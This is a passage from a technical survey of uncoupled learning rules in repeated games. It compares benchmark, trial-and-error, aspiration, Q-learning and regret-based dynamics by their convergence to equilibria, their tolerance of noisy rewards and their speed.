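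The theorem covers deterministic rules that change strategies smoothly over time and depend only on the current strategies. It does not cover random rules, rules with a memory, or special classes of games such as two-agent potential games. It does cover the replicator equation, which describes PLA's average motion without trembles. Under this equation, in the three-agent game with 1 added to every reward to make them all positive, small deviations from the mixed equilibrium grow at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time. Trembles would stop this growth only if the tremble rate were above about 14% (own calculation).

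*Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) cites earlier results that agents who store additional quantities can reach the equilibrium of this same game while remaining uncoupled. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics And Nash Equilibrium*, extended this to every finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which all agents use all their actions. For each such game, some rule of this type converges to the equilibrium when play starts near it, but no single rule works for all of them. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) uses the 2003 construction in a study of quantum learners.

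Randomness also helps. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies agents who choose at random, see everyone's actions and know their own reward functions. The table shows what these agents can achieve with a rule that stays the same from round to round.

| What agents remember | Goal | Possible in every game? |
|---|---|---|
| The last round | Play settles on a pure equilibrium, if there is one | No |
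| The last two rounds | Play settles on a pure equilibrium, if there is one | Yes |
| A fixed number of recent rounds | Long-run frequencies match an approximate equilibrium | Yes |
| A fixed number of recent rounds | The probabilities used in each round approach an approximate equilibrium | No |
| A finite amount, which may include old rounds | The probabilities used in each round approach an approximate equilibrium | Yes |

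In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than some small amount by changing its strategy.

Under the rule that needs two rounds of memory, an agent repeats its action if all agents have just played the same profile twice and its own action was a best reply. Otherwise it picks an action at random. The agents are in effect searching through all profiles, which takes a long time. In the six-node network game, 8 of the 4,096 profiles are pure equilibria, and the agents must hit one of them by chance and then repeat it by chance in the next round. This takes about two million rounds on average (own calculation).

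Payoff-based agents cannot follow this rule because they do not see whether the others repeated their actions. Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proved that no payoff-based rule makes play settle with probability one on a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. The result covers random rules and rules with unlimited memory. Hart and Mas-Colell had suspected that agents who see only their own payoffs must keep experimenting even at an apparent equilibrium. An agent that earns 4 in every round cannot tell whether an action it has not tried lately would now earn 5.

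*Completely Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2010) proves a similar result for long-run frequencies. No payoff-based rule with finite memory makes the share of rounds spent at a pure equilibrium converge to one in almost all games that have such an equilibrium. Rules of this kind can reach approximate equilibria because these leave room for a little experimentation.

A weaker goal is to play a pure equilibrium in, say, 99% of rounds, but no rule that uses only an agent's own payoffs can do this in every game. Suppose agent 3 always earns 1, and agents 1 and 2 play the Typewriter game when agent 3 plays A and Matching Pennies when it plays B. The pure equilibria all require agent 3 to play A. A second version of the game swaps A and B, so its pure equilibria all require agent 3 to play B. Agent 3 observes the same payoffs in both versions, so it plays A equally often in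 both. If it plays A in 99% of rounds, the agents can be at a pure equilibrium in at most 1% of rounds in the second version (own calculation).

The last limit is speed. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) considers how long a learning process takes when asking whether agents could plausibly learn an equilibrium. Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that no uncoupled rule can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one within a number of rounds polynomial in the number of agents. With 30 agents and two actions each, there are about a billion action profiles, and each agent starts by knowing only its own rewards. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) extended lower bounds of this kind to approximate equilibria. These bounds are for the worst case, and rules can be faster in games with more structure.

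### Rules that compare rewards with a benchmark

In 2009, Jason Marden, Peyton Young, Gürdal Arslan and Jeff Shamma published a family of rules called benchmark-based dynamics. In the simplest version for weakly acyclic games, each agent remembers a benchmark action and the reward that action last earned. It usually plays the benchmark action and occasionally tries another. If the new action earns more than the benchmark reward, the agent adopts it, and otherwise it returns to the benchmark action.

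At the mismatch (A, B) in the Typewriter game, for example, the row agent has a benchmark reward of 2. The first time it tries B, it earns 3 and adopts B at once. But a PLA agent that trembles onto B keeps it only 58% of the time when the step size is small. If agents with a benchmark experiment rarely enough in a weakly acyclic game, then after enough rounds they play a pure equilibrium with probability as close to one as the designer wants.

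Benchmarks alone are not enough if better replies lead round in a cycle with no way out. Young's trial-and-error learning, also from 2009, adds a mood, which is a label that determines how the agent behaves next. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, describes four moods:

- A **content** agent plays its benchmark action, but tries another with a small probability η and adopts it if it earns more. If the benchmark action itself earns less than before, the agent becomes watchful. If it earns more, the agent becomes hopeful.
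- A **watchful** agent repeats its benchmark action. It becomes discontent if the reward is still too low, content if the reward is back to normal and hopeful if it is higher.
- A **hopeful** agent also repeats its benchmark action. If the reward is still higher, it becomes content and raises its benchmark. If the reward is back to normal it becomes content, and if it is lower it becomes watchful.
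- A **discontent** agent picks actions at random. It accepts each one as its new benchmark with a probability that rises with the new reward and falls with the old benchmark reward.

An agent becomes discontent when other agents change their actions and lower its reward for two rounds in a row. It then chooses actions at random, which disturbs the others and can break up a cycle.

Young's theorem applies to every interdependent game with a pure equilibrium. If η is small enough, the agents in such a game play pure equilibria in at least 1 − η of all rounds. A game is interdependent if any group of agents can affect the reward of at least one agent outside the group. The example with the indifferent agent 3 is not interdependent, because agents 1 and 2 cannot affect agent 3's reward. With only two agents, the theorem holds even without interdependence.

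Which equilibrium the agents play depends on how discontent agents accept new actions. Talebi simulated a game with two pure equilibria, running 200 experiments of 50,000 rounds for each of three acceptance formulas. Under these formulas, the agents played the first equilibrium in about 47%, 71% and 12% of rounds, respectively. Bary Pradelski and Young later modified the rule so that, among the pure equilibria, the agents mostly play the one with the highest total reward.

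Agents can also leave a bad equilibrium much faster than under PLA. At (B, B) in the Typewriter game, both agents try A in the same round with probability η², which is once in 10,000 rounds if η is 1%. Each then earns 4 instead of 3 and adopts A. With a step size of 0.01, PLA agents would need more than a hundred trillion trembles to leave (own calculation).

Marden, Young and Lucy Pao published a rule in 2014 that is designed to reach the highest total reward, whether or not the outcome is an equilibrium. It has only two moods, content and discontent, and requires rewards between 0 and 1. A content agent experiments with probability η^c, where c is at least the number of agents. It stays content as long as its action and reward match its benchmark. If either differs, it takes the new pair as its benchmark and stays content with probability η^(1−u), where u is its latest reward, and otherwise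 becomes discontent. A discontent agent chooses its action at random.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this favours the total reward. In this example, the rewards are divided by 5 and η = 0.01. The chance that two discontent agents both accept a profile they happen to play is the product of their individual chances of accepting it (own calculation).

| Profile | Rewards after division | Total | Chance that both accept |
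|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.5% |
| (A, B) or (B, A) | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0% |
| (B, B) | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4% |

Multiplying the chances adds the exponents, so the result depends only on the total reward. In interdependent games, as η goes to zero, the agents spend nearly all their time at the profiles with the highest total. Here that is (A, A), whereas PLA leads to (B, B). The drawback is that agents rarely experiment, since the experimentation rate is η^c. With η = 0.01, each of two agents experiments on average at most once in 10,000 rounds, and each of six agents at most once in a trillion (own calculation).

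The aspiration learning rule of Chasparis and colleagues replaces the benchmark reward with a running average of past rewards, called the aspiration level. An agent that earns at least this level repeats its action. Otherwise, it switches with a probability proportional to the shortfall, up to a maximum. Trembles occasionally raise or lower the aspiration level by a small random amount, instead of changing the action. An agent whose aspiration level rises can become dissatisfied and try another action.

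In the Stag Hunt, this favours (A, A), the equilibrium that PLA agents mostly avoid. Suppose a dissatisfied agent switches with a probability of half its shortfall, capped at one half, and the averages have a step size of 0.01. If an agent strays from (A, A), both agents earn well below their aspirations of about 5 at every other profile, so they keep switching until they return to (A, A), which takes about four rounds on average. Their aspirations fall by at most 0.16 in the meantime. If an agent strays from (B, B), the pair is about equally likely to end up at (A, A) or back at (B, B) (own calculation).

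Chasparis and colleagues proved a general version for strict coordination games, in which some set of profiles gives every agent strictly more than any profile outside the set. As the tremble rate and then the step size go to zero, the agents spend nearly all their time in this set. The result requires either that each agent earn its highest possible reward throughout the set, or that the agents' rewards at any one profile be close together.

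They also studied games in which agents compete for a shared resource. For example, a radio transmits successfully only if it uses more power than every other radio on the channel. In symmetric games of this kind, the agents take turns, so each succeeds equally often in the long run. The rule for maximising total reward has no such guarantee.

### Rules that average rewards

An agent can also use Q-learning, which estimates what each action earns. In the version that David Leslie and Edmund Collins analysed in 2005, an agent keeps one estimate per action and moves it a little toward each new reward from that action. The agent gives actions with higher estimates higher probabilities, but no probability reaches zero. If the estimates are 4 and 2, and probabilities are proportional to e^(2 × estimate), the agent plays the action with the higher estimate 98% of the time (own calculation).

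Unlike a PLA agent, a Q-learner does not favour an action just because it has played it often. But its payoff estimates go out of date when the other agents change their strategies. According to Chasparis, convergence results for fully independent Q-learners cover only two-agent games in which the agents' interests are either opposed or identical, and the results for identical interests also require a technical condition.

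Arslan and Serdar Yüksel solved this problem with exploration phases. All agents keep their policies fixed during a phase, apart from random experiments, so each faces a stable environment and can accurately estimate what its actions earn. At the end of a phase, agents may switch to better policies. The method converges in weakly acyclic games, including games with a state that changes as the agents act. Chasparis objects that the agents need a common clock, which partly defeats the purpose of a distributed rule.

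Regret-minimising rules estimate an agent's regret, which is how much more it would have earned if it had played a certain other action every time it played a given one. With regret matching, which Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, an agent switches to another action with a probability proportional to this regret. The original version requires the agent to see the others' actions and know its own reward function. A payoff-based agent can estimate the missing rewards by dividing each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. If it plays A 10% of the time and earns 4, it counts the reward as 40. Since it plays A in one round out of ten, the average is still 4.

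If all agents make these regrets vanish, the long-run frequencies of their action profiles approach the set of correlated equilibria. A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over action profiles such that, if a mediator drew a profile from it and told each agent only its own action, no agent could gain by choosing a different one. In the Typewriter game, one such distribution is a coin flip between (A, A) and (B, B).

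Agents can approach correlated equilibria in polynomial time in every finite game, and the number of messages needed grows with the inverse square of the accuracy. Hart, as Talebi reports, explains the difference from Nash equilibria by noting that correlated equilibria solve linear inequalities, while Nash equilibria are fixed points of nonlinear functions. But frequencies can converge while play does not settle. In Talebi's simulation of Matching Pennies, average play over windows of 200 rounds remained unstable.

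Regret testing is designed to reach Nash equilibria, including mixed ones. Each agent keeps a mixed strategy for a long phase, occasionally tries other actions, and estimates its regret. If the regret is too large, it picks a new strategy at random. Otherwise it usually keeps the old one. A refined version converges with probability one to a Nash equilibrium in generic games (those without coincidental ties between rewards). Talebi describes such rules as little smarter than exhaustive search, with a running time that grows exponentially with the number of agents and actions. He also suspects that the refined version fails if agents do not switch phases at the same time.

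### Do reinforcement rules handle noise better?

Chasparis based his 2017 work on two observations. Reinforcement schemes, among which he counts PLA and Q-learning, handle noisy rewards by filtering them indirectly, while aspiration-based schemes, which include the benchmark and mood rules, have stronger convergence guarantees for large numbers of agents.

The first observation applies to the benchmark and mood rules in their original form, which assumes exact rewards. Suppose a trial-and-error learner at an equilibrium measures its reward with small random errors, and its benchmark is the true reward. Each measurement is then too low half the time, and two low ones in a row make the agent discontent. This happens after six rounds on average, however small the errors are. Agents who maximise total reward become discontent more often, because they are certain to stay content only if the reward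 matches the benchmark exactly. At (A, A) in the Prisoner's Dilemma example, each would have about an 84% chance of becoming discontent in every round (own calculation).

In aspiration learning, the harm errors do depends on their size. With errors spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, and the switching probabilities used above, an agent at (A, A) in the Stag Hunt would try another action about once in 40 rounds (own calculation). Trembling less would not prevent these switches, because the errors cause them.

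A designer can repair these rules if the measurement errors have a known bound. The benchmark is also a noisy measurement, so two measurements of the same reward can differ by up to twice that bound. An agent could ignore differences up to this size, but it would then miss small improvements, and the original theorem would not cover the modified rule.

The 2009 benchmark family also has a version for noisy rewards, in which agents compare averages over synchronised phases. In 2025 Chasparis still described it as the only aspiration-based approach to address noise. If two actions have rewards of 4 and 3, and measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an agent that compares one measurement of each picks the wrong action 24% of the time. Comparing averages of 11 measurements each reduces this to 1% (own calculation). He objects that long phases make agents slow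 to react when the game changes.

PLA needs no phases and tolerates measurement errors, but it is slower. Consider a single agent choosing between rewards of 4 and 3.9, again with errors of standard deviation 1. Averaging about 1,100 measurements of each action, or about 2,200 rounds in total, identifies the better one with 99% certainty. A PLA agent that starts undecided needs a step size of about 0.0013 to settle on the better action with the same certainty, and then takes about 35,000 rounds to reach a 99% probability of playing it. With perfect measurements it would still take about 33,000 rounds (own calculation).

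PLA therefore handles noise better than rules that react to single rewards, but not better than rules that average. Unlike rules that average in phases, it doesn't need agents to all hold their strategies fixed during the same period. Independent Q-learners and regret minimisers share this advantage, since they also average without phases.

### Do aspiration rules converge more widely?

The second observation is correct for trial-and-error learning. In weakly acyclic games with positive rewards and no ties, PLA agents also concentrate on pure equilibria, so the two rules differ in games where better replies can trap the agents away from a pure equilibrium.

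Suppose Matching Pennies pays 2 for a win and 1 for a loss, and again add a third action C. This time, if only one agent plays C, it earns 0.5 and its partner earns 2, while if both play C, they earn 3 each. (C, C) is the only pure equilibrium, but no chain of better replies leads there from heads and tails. Under PLA, the exponent is about 2 for leaving the cycle between heads and tails and 0.33 for leaving (C, C), so with a small step size and rare trembles, agents spend nearly all their time in the cycle (own calculation). Trial-and-error learners instead play (C, C) nearly all the time, because Young's theorem covers this game.

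Some aspiration-based rules cover no more games than PLA. The efficiency theorem for aspiration learning applies only to certain coordination games, and the benchmark rules were designed for weakly acyclic games. In those coordination games, aspiration learning leads to a better outcome than PLA, as in the Stag Hunt.

To combine the two approaches, Chasparis added an aspiration level to PLA. An agent that follows this variant still stores and updates a strategy, but it also compares each reward with a running average of its past ones. In 2025 he presented the variant as the first learning-automata scheme to address both weakly acyclic games and noisy rewards.

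Agents see their own actions and rewards under every rule in the table, so the second column lists only what else they need. Most of the guarantees hold only if agents tremble or experiment rarely enough, take small enough steps or keep their phases long enough.

| Rule | What agents need besides their own actions and rewards | Synchronised phases | Noisy rewards | Games covered | Kind of convergence | Known speed |
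|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA | An upper limit on rewards | No | Yes, if errors are bounded | Weakly acyclic, positive rewards, no ties | Most time at pure equilibria | No general bound; leaving a bad equilibrium can take exponentially long as steps shrink |
| Benchmark-based | Nothing; a common clock if rewards are noisy | Only if rewards are noisy | Yes, with phases | Weakly acyclic | Pure equilibrium with high probability in late rounds | No general bound |
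| Trial-and-error | Nothing | No | No | Interdependent, or two agents, with a pure equilibrium | Most time at pure equilibria | Not polynomial in the number of agents in the worst case |
| Mood-based, for total reward | Limits on rewards and on the number of agents | No | No | Interdependent | Most time at the highest total reward | No general bound; experiments become extremely rare with many agents |
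| Aspiration learning | Limits on rewards | No | No | Certain strict coordination games | Most time at efficient profiles | No general bound |
| Independent Q-learning | Nothing | No | Yes | Two agents with opposed or identical interests | Strategies approach a smoothed equilibrium | No general bound |
| Q-learning with phases | A common clock, and the state if the game has one | Yes | Yes | Weakly acyclic | Equilibrium with high probability | Depends on the length of the phases |
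| Regret-minimising | Limits on rewards | No | Yes | All finite games | Frequencies approach correlated equilibria | Polynomial |
| Regret testing | A common clock | Yes | Averages within each phase | Generic | Strategies approach a Nash equilibrium | Exponential in the number of agents and actions |
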